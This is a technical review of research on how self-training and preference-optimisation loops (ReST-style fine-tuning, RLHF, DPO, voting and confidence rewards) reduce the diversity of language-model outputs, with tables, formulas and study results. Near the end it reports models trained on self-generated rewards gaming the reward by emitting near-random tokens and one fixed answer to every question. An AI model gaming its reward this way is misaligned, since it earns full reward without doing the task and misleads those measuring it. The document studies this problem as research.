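Sampling drift is easier to see when the loop also keeps wrong answers, because the filter no longer changes accuracy. As a control in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct once on five of its own independent solutions to each programming problem, right or wrong. Pass@100 changed by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points on three benchmarks.

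Among programs that passed the tests, the average difference in structure (ignoring superficial differences such as variable names) fell from 0.072 to 0.043 on one benchmark but rose slightly on the other two. The formula with n = 5 predicts a 20% fall on all three. One light round of real fine-tuning evidently does not follow the formula, possibly because of shared parameters.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran much longer loops with restarts. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a mystical tone, then in each later round trained a fresh copy of the initial model on the previous model's outputs. With enough examples per round, the tone stayed roughly constant for 20 rounds. This agrees with the prediction that unfiltered retraining changes nothing on average, although the outputs could still have become less varied while the tone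 held steady.

A large n helps only if the samples are independent, and Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found a common setting where they are not. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. A quality filter kept 2,100 texts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. Sampling drift should be negligible with 2,100 texts, but in one run the share of distinct 4-grams fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations.

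The cause was the random seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws. The researchers used vLLM, a program for running language models, which assigns each token v a random number q_v and picks the token with the largest p_v / q_v, where p_v is the token's probability. When all requests use the same seed, they get the same random numbers at each step, so sampling favors the same words at the same positions in unrelated texts. If the next generation reuses the seed, sampling favors those words again, after fine-tuning has already made them more probable.

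| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B after three generations | StableLM-3B after three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all requests, reused every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Shared by all requests, new every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| One per request, reused every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| One per request, new every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The damage also extended to the model's parameters. When Liu and Han gave each request its own seed, the collapsed StableLM-2 model still opened 46% of its texts with the same phrase. They found a similar pattern in data from a published study, where three quarters of the texts in one released set occurred 54 to 60 times each. Anyone who sees a fast collapse should therefore check that the sampling code gives every request a separate seed before blaming the training method.

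Most conditions in *Break Step* were run only once, and the collapse did not occur in the two models that Liu and Han tested at temperature 0.7. With separate seeds, three of the eight models still became incoherent within three generations. Their share of distinct 4-grams stayed high because the incoherent text was varied. StableLM-2 scored about the same whether each generation started over or continued from the previous one.

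### Ranking responses instead of accepting them

A filter preserves the proportions of different approaches only if it treats all acceptable responses alike. Many pipelines instead keep the best few, which can turn a tiny difference in quality into a large difference in share. Suppose each prompt has five candidates, one from each of five approaches, and the pipeline keeps the top two. An approach that always ranks first will grow from 20% of the candidates to half of the new dataset, even if its responses are only slightly better.

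*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Qwen3-8B read 50 short passages and wrote its own templates, or instructions for turning a passage into training text. It proposed five templates in each round. The researchers trained copies of the model on the resulting texts and tested how well each copy answered questions about a passage it could no longer see. For each passage, they kept the two best templates that had improved accuracy, then fine-tuned the current model to write similar templates.

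Similarity among the five templates rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 within two rounds. Many of the later templates were requests for metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. Accuracy on separate passages rose only slightly, from 26.3% to 28.7%. In a second version, the model also received an archive of the best and worst earlier templates, and similarity rose further, from 0.81 to 0.98. Accuracy reached 45.1% and then fell to 36.5%.

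Cheong and colleagues blame the selection of the top two, which let slightly better templates dominate the data. That fits the arithmetic above, but they did not try a different selection rule. The narrowing of templates also cannot explain all of the later decline, because accuracy fell from 50.3% to 40.7% even with a fixed, human-written template. In the archive version, the prompt showed the same two top templates throughout, which is another possible reason the model repeated them.

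### Fine-tuning past the peak

Each round of expert iteration includes supervised fine-tuning, and too much of it can reduce diversity by itself. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten passes through 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems with ready-made solutions. They sampled 100 responses to each test problem. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and declined. Gemma's responses also contained fewer distinct answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations.

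The solutions did not come from the models being trained, so this experiment isolates the effect of fine-tuning from the feedback loop. Its result can also be reconciled with the higher pass@k under ReST-EM, because a model's pass@k can fall from its peak and still be above the base model's. Singh and colleagues compared their trained models with the base model, whereas Dang and colleagues compared late checkpoints with the best earlier one.

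Fine-tuning split the test problems into those that the model nearly always solved and those that it nearly never did. Dang and colleagues relate this split to pass@k with an upper bound:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (average error² + variance of the error)^(k/2)

The error on a problem is 1 minus its pass@1. For k = 2 the two sides of the bound are equal, so at a given average error, more variance in error across problems means a lower pass@2. For larger k the bound is loose. For the trained model in the opening section's ten-problem example, the upper bound on pass@8 is 97%, while the true value is 60%.

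Some attempts are lost because the model repeats an answer. On school word problems, the best ordinary sampling method solved 57% with two attempts. An ideal procedure that submitted the model's two most probable distinct answers would have solved 76%. The model could still produce many of the right answers it missed, but its second attempt repeated its first.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) state in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a workshop version of their work, that neither reinforcement learning nor self-improvement restored pass@k after it had fallen. Wu, Li and Liu argue in *Self-Improvement Reversal in Post-Training* that pass@1 alone is a poor test of self-improvement.

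Dang and colleagues restored most of the lost pass@k by averaging two checkpoints. They set every parameter to the midpoint between its value after the first pass through the data and its value at the end of training. The averaged model had a higher pass@k than the final checkpoint and often a higher pass@1 too. On a harder mathematics benchmark, it did 5 to 7% better when a scoring model or a majority vote chose among many responses. Raising the temperature also increased pass@k but lowered average accuracy.

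The averaged model was also a better starting point for GRPO, reaching higher accuracy with less data than either the early or the late checkpoint. Averaging may help less in other settings. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a broad reasoning dataset, pass@k rose more slowly but never fell, so there was less for averaging to correct.

### Training on deliberately different attempts

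If independent samples mostly repeat one approach, a developer can ask the model for different approaches. Fithian and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write five solutions to each problem in sequence, showing it the earlier solutions and asking for something new each time. They then deleted the earlier solutions from the prompt and, without using a verifier, fine-tuned the model on each solution as if it had written that solution independently.

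| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@100 before | Pass@100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short Python functions) | 75.7% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% |
| MBPP+ (basic Python tasks) | 66.5% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 35.7% | 29.3% | 50.7% | 63.2% |

The control with independent solutions barely changed pass@100, so the variety of the data explains the gain. Pass@100 also rose on problems outside the training data. The method helps when the model gets at least two or three attempts at a problem, but it lowers single-attempt accuracy somewhat, by 6 points on DS-1000. Fithian and colleagues ran only one round, so they don't know whether the gain would last over more rounds.

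Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, have the model plan its approaches before it writes any solution. With Verbalized Sampling, the model lists several approaches and estimates a probability for each. With their own method, GROOT, it draws up a tree of possible decisions and picks different paths through it. They then add each approach to a separate prompt as an instruction, and leave that instruction out of the training data.

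They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,833 programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four samples per problem, independent sampling solved 42 of them and GROOT solved 155. The next table shows how the trained models did on similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
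| Correct, 4 independent samples per problem | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Correct, 64 independent samples at temperature 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Correct, 4 GROOT samples | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| Correct, 4 Verbalized Sampling samples | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Incorrect only, 4 GROOT samples | 1.1% | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| Incorrect only, 4 Verbalized Sampling samples | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

Gurung and colleagues conclude that diversity can matter more than correctness. Their programming results don't quite establish this, because almost all attempts at these problems fail, so the incorrect datasets were probably much larger than the correct ones. In a second task, planning the next part of a story, they matched the dataset sizes. With eight tries, a model trained on the worst GROOT plans produced a good plan for 7.5% of passages, compared with 6.8% after training on good independent plans and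 10.6% after training on good GROOT plans. Variety still helped, but training on bad varied plans was only slightly better than training on good independent ones.

The choice of test problems also somewhat favors the new methods. The original model nearly always failed on these problems, so a model that merely behaves differently has an advantage over one that still resembles it. The gap is still large, though, and training on independent samples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher model did not close it. With a longer response limit, training on the teacher's samples gave a pass@64 of 13.4%, compared with 20.1% for GROOT and 22.8% for Verbalized Sampling with the small model's own samples.

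The more varied models kept most of their advantage after reinforcement learning. Pass@64 rose from 15.5% to 18.0% for the GROOT model and fell from 17.5% to 16.0% for the Verbalized Sampling model, while the model trained on four independent samples reached 10.9%. With a second model, Nemotron3 Nano-4B, all starting points led to about equal results, though the varied ones got there sooner.

### A correct answer as the teacher

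A newer form of self-distillation uses accepted responses as hints. The model answers a question several times, and a verifier finds a correct response. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, takes the question and that response as input and computes next-token probabilities for each attempt. Training then moves the model towards the teacher's probabilities, so every token gets its own correction, unlike in GRPO.

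Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) show in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that this method can favour common answers even with unlimited samples. With a fixed teacher and no KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to a geometric average of the teacher's probabilities, taken over all the correct responses the teacher could be given as demonstrations.

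Suppose 75% of correct responses take route A and 25% take route B, and the teacher assigns 16 times as much probability to the route it has just been shown as to the other. The ratio of A to B then rises from 3 to 16^(0.75 − 0.25) = 4, and the next round raises it to about 5.3. If the teacher assigned only 4 times as much probability to the route it had been shown, the ratio would fall from 3 to 2. The theory therefore allows narrowing but doesn't require it, and experiments are needed to determine which case applies.

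In their experiments, the method narrowed the model. They compared it with GRPO on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics:

| Model and method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

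Pass@16 is a weak measure on multiple-choice questions, since a model guessing at random among four options would score 99%. Token entropy was also a poor guide here, because it was higher under self-distillation than under GRPO.

A path-finding task gives stronger evidence. Each graph offered several routes to a target, each running through one category, such as birds or fruits. Self-distilled models used the fewest categories. When Nicolicioiu and colleagues removed a link from some routes, they found that these models solved almost none of the resulting problems, while models trained with GRPO and a reward for variety did much better. Giving the teacher more varied correct examples from other models did not help, so the loss of diversity does not come only from a narrow set of examples.

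## What happens in online preference optimization?

Programs can't check a chat model's answers to most requests, so developers train it on comparisons made by people or by another model. Two good answers then rarely get exactly the same score, and training can make the model give the slightly preferred one almost every time, even with unlimited samples.

### From comparisons to a target distribution

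The older procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a second network that gives every response a score r. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If 52.5% of people prefer A, the gap is log(0.525 / 0.475) = 0.10.

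The policy then learns to maximize its average score minus a KL penalty of strength β:

J = E[r(y)] − β E[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

The reference model π_ref is usually the fine-tuned model from which this stage starts. To find the best policy, multiply π_ref(y) by e^(r(y)/β) for every response and divide by the sum of these products, Z. The result is a probability distribution, π*, and substituting it into J gives

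J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy has no effect on the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π* itself:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In the ratio of two answers, Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Answers with equal rewards therefore keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. A reward gap of 0.1 between two answers multiplies their probability ratio by about 7 at β = 0.05 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β.

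### Is the objective designed to collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that correctly solving the problem reduces diversity. A rare answer that is as good as a common one remains rarer at any value of β. When β is small, an answer that is slightly worse than another nearly disappears.

In one of their examples, the better of two answers has a reward of 1 and the worse a reward of 0.75, but the reference model gives the worse one 6.7 times as often. The two end up equally likely at β = 0.132. At β = 0.15 the worse answer is 1.3 times as likely as the better one. At β = 0.10 the better answer is 1.8 times as likely, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. Keeping both answers likely requires a β that suits this pair, but a real run uses the same β for every pair and prompt.

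The argument is strong when rewards are unequal but weaker when they are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward answer is likely. A policy that inherits a 15-to-1 probability ratio between equally rewarded answers from the reference model fails that standard, even though training has not narrowed the distribution.

Their own experiment also shows more narrowing than the objective requires. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Under the formula, 1 would have stayed ahead by the same margin as in the base model, so the runs that settled on 2 must have got there through the training process, for example through the drift and sampling noise that also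 narrow RLVR.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because π* gives a nonzero probability to every answer that the reference model can produce. This seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, but both results follow from the same formula. An answer that is 22,000 times less likely than another still has a nonzero probability, but a user would almost never see it.

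### A slim majority takes over

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of this when people's preferences differ. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the trained model practically ignores a minority's preference. Suppose the prompt is "Please suggest a drink" and the reference model offers coffee and tea equally often. The table gives the share of responses that offer coffee under π*.

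| People who prefer coffee | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 69% | 98% |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The reward model in this example is perfect, so better data would not help. Even at β = 1, the match depends on the reference model answering "coffee" and "tea" equally often. If it answered "coffee" three times as often as "tea", a 51% majority for coffee would become 76%.

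Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1. This makes the optimal policy proportional to e^r, so it matches the preference shares. They had to restrict the method to text that resembles natural language. The divergence between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so most of the mismatch remained.

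Matching people's preferences makes sense for matters of taste, such as drinks, but not for facts, where the model would repeat a common error as often as people choose it. A Bradley–Terry score also cannot distinguish a population that is nearly indifferent from one split into two camps with strong opposing views, because both can produce the same 51% preference for one answer.

### Training directly on pairs

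DPO skips the reward model. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, so a policy's own probabilities imply a score for every response. Putting those scores into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels Z and leaves a loss for each pair of a winner w and a loser l:

m = β [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))]

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−m)))

With ideal data, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. But its loss on a pair of responses depends only on how much the probability of the preferred response has changed relative to that of the rejected one. If the preferred response falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.5%, the loss still improves. The lost 14.5 percentage points go to other responses, and the loss for this pair does not control which.

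*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews theoretical and experimental work in which DPO often lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, including an argument that the preferred response's probability must fall. Responses drawn from the reference model must lose some log-probability on average, because training changes that average by −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. But the average covers both preferred and rejected responses, so the rejected ones alone could account for the fall.

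Much of the lost probability goes to whatever the model already favoured, which researchers call the squeezing effect. After a losing response diverges from the winning one, training acts directly on each of its remaining tokens only by pushing that token's probability down. A gradient step of size 1 against one token raises the logit of each other token by that other token's own probability, so the most likely of them gains most.

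| Token | Before | After pushing down the 5% token | After pushing down the 60% token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 71% | 46% |
| Second | 20% | 16% | 28% |
| Third | 15% | 11% | 20% |
| Fourth | 5% | 1% | 6% |

Pushing down the rare token lowers its probability by 4 points, but it also lowers the combined probability of the two middle tokens by nearly 8 points, and the most likely token gains all of this. Pushing down the most likely token spreads probability out.

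*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces the squeezing effect to the downward updates on losing responses. The effect on winning responses depends on parameters being shared across responses. If every complete response had its own logit, the upward push on the winner and the downward push on the loser would cancel for all responses outside the pair, and DPO would always raise the winner.

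### New pairs from the current model

Online DPO replaces the fixed pairs with new ones sampled from the current model, which changes which tokens are pushed down. Losing responses in a fixed dataset often come from people or other models and contain many tokens that are unlikely under the current model, whereas the model's own losing responses consist mostly of likely tokens. If the tokens in losing responses were random draws from the current model, the average downward push at each position would be zero, because each rare token would receive its large push only rarely. Sampling new pairs from the current model should therefore weaken the squeeze.

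It also brings back the advantage of the more common answer. In the earlier example, with correct route A at 30%, correct route B at 10% and a wrong answer at 60%, A meets the wrong answer in 36% of random pairs and B in only 12%. Each win has the same weight at first, so A's logit rises three times as fast. With one logit per answer, the log-ratio of A to B initially drifts in proportion to

(p_A − p_B) × p_wrong

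which is the same expression as for the policy gradient. Comparisons between A and B work against the drift if the judge picks at random between equally good answers, because DPO then pulls their ratio back towards the reference model's. With β = 0.1 and these starting probabilities, however, that pull is only about a fortieth as strong as the drift by the time the ratio has grown by a factor of 2.7. If the developers discard ties, there is no pull at all.

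Developers can also replace the reference model between rounds, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps in the R1-Zero run. Each round that reaches its optimum then multiplies the ratio by e^(gap/β) again, so a penalty that looks moderate in each round only weakly restrains the whole run. For a reward gap of 0.1, five rounds at β = 0.05 multiply the ratio by about 22,000, the same as a single round at β = 0.01.

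### What feedback training did to chat models

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on example summaries, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons, and trained the policy with PPO at β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts before and after PPO training. After training, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, but a third measure, based on whether summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference.

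In these experiments, raising β lowered both performance and the diversity of summaries of the same post. If training had reached the optimum π*, a larger β would instead have kept the policy closer to the fine-tuned model, whose outputs are more varied. The formula for π* is therefore a poor guide to the results of a finite PPO run.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts, using a reward model to score fresh samples. With GRPO, the reward rose from 10.94 to 14.80, while the average embedding distance between responses fell from 0.220 to 0.193. The number of functionally distinct responses barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, and variety of wording increased. Online training against a reward model can therefore improve scores with only a small loss of variety, at least in a short run on a small model.

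Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the OLMo 3 models through every stage of their training. The 7-billion-parameter base model has a Think version, which reasons before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity as the embedding distance between final answers. The table shows how much each stage changed diversity, in percentage points of the base model's level.

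| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on fresh samples | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% |

In both versions, the largest loss of diversity came from fine-tuning, before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues think the Think model's diversity probably dropped steeply because it learned from about 2.3 million responses written by only two teacher models. Instruct fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model but used broader data, which restored some diversity, so DPO had more to remove.

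These figures are the closest thing to a comparison of offline and online training, and the offline stage reduced the diversity of answers more in both versions. But the online stage used different rewards, including verifiers, had no KL penalty, and came last, when little diversity remained. A fair test would compare training on fixed pairs with training on freshly sampled pairs, using the same judge, prompts and β.

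Some of the lost variety was in incorrect outputs. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the drop in variety remained on an instruction-following test, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on one of two programming benchmarks. On story prompts, the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while a judge model preferred the final models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

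### The judge's taste and the sampling loop

A judge that strongly favors certain kinds of answers would reduce diversity even if the policy never trained on its own samples. Kirk and colleagues tested this by drawing 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and returning the one that scored highest under the reward model used for RLHF, with no further training. When they compared one summary per post, the selected summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary samples from the fine-tuned model, while RLHF summaries were slightly less varied. The reward model's preferences alone therefore cannot explain why RLHF summaries of different posts became more alike. Kirk and colleagues did not report this comparison for summaries of the same post, where RLHF reduced diversity much more, so the test provides less evidence about the cause of that loss.

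In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, without sampling responses during training. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, one for each side. For RLHF on Llama-3.1, they avoided sampling noise by calculating the average reward and the KL penalty exactly from the probabilities of the two options. For DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, they used fixed preference pairs. Both models increasingly chose the trained side by default, including on topics that the training questions had not covered.

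One-sided training is expected to shift a model's default. More surprisingly, the models also became less steerable, meaning less able to take the other side when a prompt explicitly asked for it. They started out highly steerable in both directions, but as training continued or the KL penalty weakened, they more often gave the trained side's answer whatever the prompt requested. Steerability declined later in free-form writing, and some models that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it in their own words.

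When steering failed, the models usually also failed to identify which answer matched the requested view. Dierking and colleagues studied Llama models whose steerability had fallen to near zero after supervised fine-tuning towards one side. They briefly trained these models to recognize which answer expressed which view. Steerability rose above 90%, and the models largely kept their trained default. Some of this gain may be practice at a closely related task, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording. Still, the quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning had made the other view hard to reach without erasing it.

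The two studies show that a one-sided signal is enough to reduce a model's diversity without any sampling, and that RLHF can reduce it in ways that selecting the outputs the judge prefers does not. Neither study measures how much each cause contributes in an ordinary chat model. When the model acts as its own judge, the two causes merge, because its own tendencies become the preferences that training amplifies.

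### Choosing a less common winner

An online pipeline usually chooses the highest-scoring response as the winner of each preference pair. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but samples a pool of responses and divides them by a quality threshold. The winner is the most unusual response above the threshold, and the loser is the most common kind below it. If five acceptable responses suggest coffee and one suggests tea, DivPO chooses the tea response as the winner. Once tea becomes the more common suggestion, it chooses a coffee response instead, so the selection favors whichever acceptable answer is currently less common.

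The drawback is that a barely acceptable response can beat an excellent one. The method also depends on the judge in cases where the judge is probably least reliable, since an odd response that the judge passes by mistake is likely to win.

DivPO is the strongest baseline that *Forty Shades of Blue* compares with MoDA, a reinforcement learning method that rewards good responses for differing from one another. The DivPO model scored 0.274 on embedding distance, with 2.86 effective responses, while the MoDA model scored 0.482, with 4.4 effective responses. Neither method sacrificed accuracy for variety, since average accuracy on general benchmarks rose above the starting model's by about 3 points with DivPO and 10 points with MoDA. Part of the gap in variety is to be expected, because MoDA trains directly on embedding distance and gives the model a different role number for each response.

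Neither method lets a developer decide how often each view should appear. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching to allow this. It adds a penalty when the mix of stances in the model's responses departs from a chosen target. In two preliminary tests, it moved the mix of stances on one value closer to the target while the reward pushed the model toward one side of a different value. The method pools its ratings across prompts, so a model could meet an even target without varying its stance on any single question, by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest.

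## When does the loop strengthen a model's own errors and habits?

A verifier that checks answers against the correct ones keeps common mistakes from earning rewards. Some developers train without one because the problems have no labels or nobody knows the answers. The reward then has to come from the model itself, and a mistake the model makes often enough can earn the full reward. Even with a reliable verifier, training strengthens whatever tends to accompany a correct answer, including faulty reasoning and habits of style.

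### Letting the model vote on the answer

The simplest substitute for a verifier is a vote. The model answers a question several times, a program finds the most common final answer, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 otherwise. Two groups developed the idea at about the same time. Zuo and colleagues called their version test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), because a model can use it to train on the questions it is about to be tested on. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues called theirs self-rewarded training in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025).

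Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 30%. On a second question, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the leading wrong answer 30%. If each round of training reaches the optimum for the current vote, and the next round uses the resulting model as its reference, every round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). The table sets β, the penalty strength, to 1, which is much higher than in real runs, to make the steps visible.

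| Rounds | Question 1, wrong favourite | Question 1, right answer | Question 2, right favourite | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 64% | 41% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 83% | 46% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% | 93% | 48% |
| 4 | 97% | 1% | 97% | 49% |

Average accuracy approaches 50%, a gain of 15 points, although the model has lost the first question. If voting takes every question to either 0 or 100%, then

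net gain = share of questions whose most common answer is right − starting accuracy

For a mix of these two kinds of question, training leaves accuracy unchanged if the model's most common answer before training is right on a third of them. If that answer is right on 20% of the questions, accuracy falls from 32% to 20%, and if it is right on 80%, accuracy rises from 38% to 80%. A user could get the same final accuracy without training by sampling many answers to each question and taking the most common one. Training makes that repeated sampling unnecessary, but it also removes right answers that were second most common.

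*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) states this outcome as a theorem. It assumes that the most common answer never changes and that its probability rises with every update. The policy then converges on that answer, and the total probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step. The theorem is more convincing about the direction of the change than about its speed. A probability that rises at every step can still level off below 1, and the factor e^(−1/β) assumes that each update goes all the way to the optimum, which a single gradient step doesn't do. With two answers and one logit each, small policy-gradient steps reduce the less common answer's probability only in proportion to 1 divided by training time.

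The assumption of a stable favourite also holds only for large groups. On the first question, the right answer would win the vote in about 37% of groups of eight rollouts and about 25% of groups of 32, if a coin toss settles ties. A few chance results in early votes can therefore lead the model to the right answer on a question it would otherwise have got wrong, or the reverse.

### Rewarding the model for being sure

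Other methods skip the vote and reward responses the model is confident about, on the assumption that confident answers are more often right. He et al. trained the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with voting and with four such rewards, and found that the methods failed in different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common final answer | Slow decline |
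| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Response probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Likely tokens on average | Repeated text |
| Negative token entropy | Low uncertainty at each position | Repeated text |

The answers get short because multiplying token probabilities penalizes length. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each have a product of about 35%, while a hundred such tokens have a product of about 0.003%. Averaging the probabilities removes this penalty but rewards repetition. Once a phrase has occurred several times, the model assigns a probability close to 100% to its next occurrence, so repeating it raises the response's average.

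Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, argue that confidence rewards have to lower entropy. For negative token entropy this is almost a matter of definition, since maximizing the average of −H means minimizing H. For average log-probability, they use the covariance identity. At a single position, the reward for a token is log π and its average is −H, so the advantage is log π + H. A natural-gradient step then gives

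ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, log π + H) = −η Var(log π)

Variance is never negative, so under this approximation entropy cannot rise. If one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%, a step with η = 0.1 lowers entropy from 0.325 to 0.283 nats, whichever token is correct. With a verifier, entropy at the same position rises when the rare token is correct.

The proofs for log-probability and self-certainty treat logits as independent, so they describe only a strong tendency in real networks. The argument about token entropy also doesn't specify whether the model lowers its entropy by becoming more confident at each position or by generating text with more positions where it is already confident. A policy gradient that treats the reward as a fixed number encourages only the second, and repetitive text contains many such positions.

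### The rise and the fall

These rewards usually work well at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems using voting-based rewards, then tested it on separate competition problems. Peak accuracy was about twice the base model's for all three training sets. For two of them, it essentially matched the peak from training with known answers. For the third, DAPO (about 17,400 problems), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what training with known answers eventually achieved, then fell sharply.

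He and colleagues found the same pattern in their runs on DAPO. The voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the rewards matched the known answers less and less. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for all five rewards, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Training with the most stable combination of settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps. In *No Free Lunch*, three base models trained on confidence rewards generally improved for only about 20 steps.

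Steps vary in size, so the number of problems processed is a better way to compare runs. The decline began after about 2,600 problems in *No Free Lunch* and after 6,400 to 9,600 in Shafayat and colleagues' run, while He and colleagues' most stable run lasted for about 68,000, or four passes through the data. The studies also used different models and rewards, so the range can't be attributed to a single cause. A developer therefore can't assume that a number of steps that was safe in someone else's run will be safe in their own.

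If the model only converged on its most common answer to each question, accuracy would climb to the level of a majority vote and stay there, so something else must cause the fall. Shafayat and colleagues found that their collapsed model wrote a string of nearly random tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost any question. An answer that never changes wins every vote, so it earns the maximum reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Solving all the problems would earn the same reward but is much harder.

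Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, rewarding a stock answer on one question makes that answer more likely on others, and the model can end up giving it to every question. In the DAPO run, the voting reward and the distance from the base model both jumped when accuracy dropped, which fits a switch to a new strategy better than gradual sharpening. As with template collapse in agents, someone tracking token entropy could miss this failure. In this case, the random tokens keep entropy high.

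*No Free Lunch* attributes most of the early rise to better instruction following, and reports that reasoning improved only slightly before it declined. Words that mark a turn or a justification, such as "but", "wait" and "because", became rarer as training went on. Models are usually less certain when they produce such words, so a reward for certainty discourages their use. Instruction-tuned models, which already follow instructions well, gained little from confidence rewards. Unlike the other base models, Qwen2.5-Math kept improving throughout its run.

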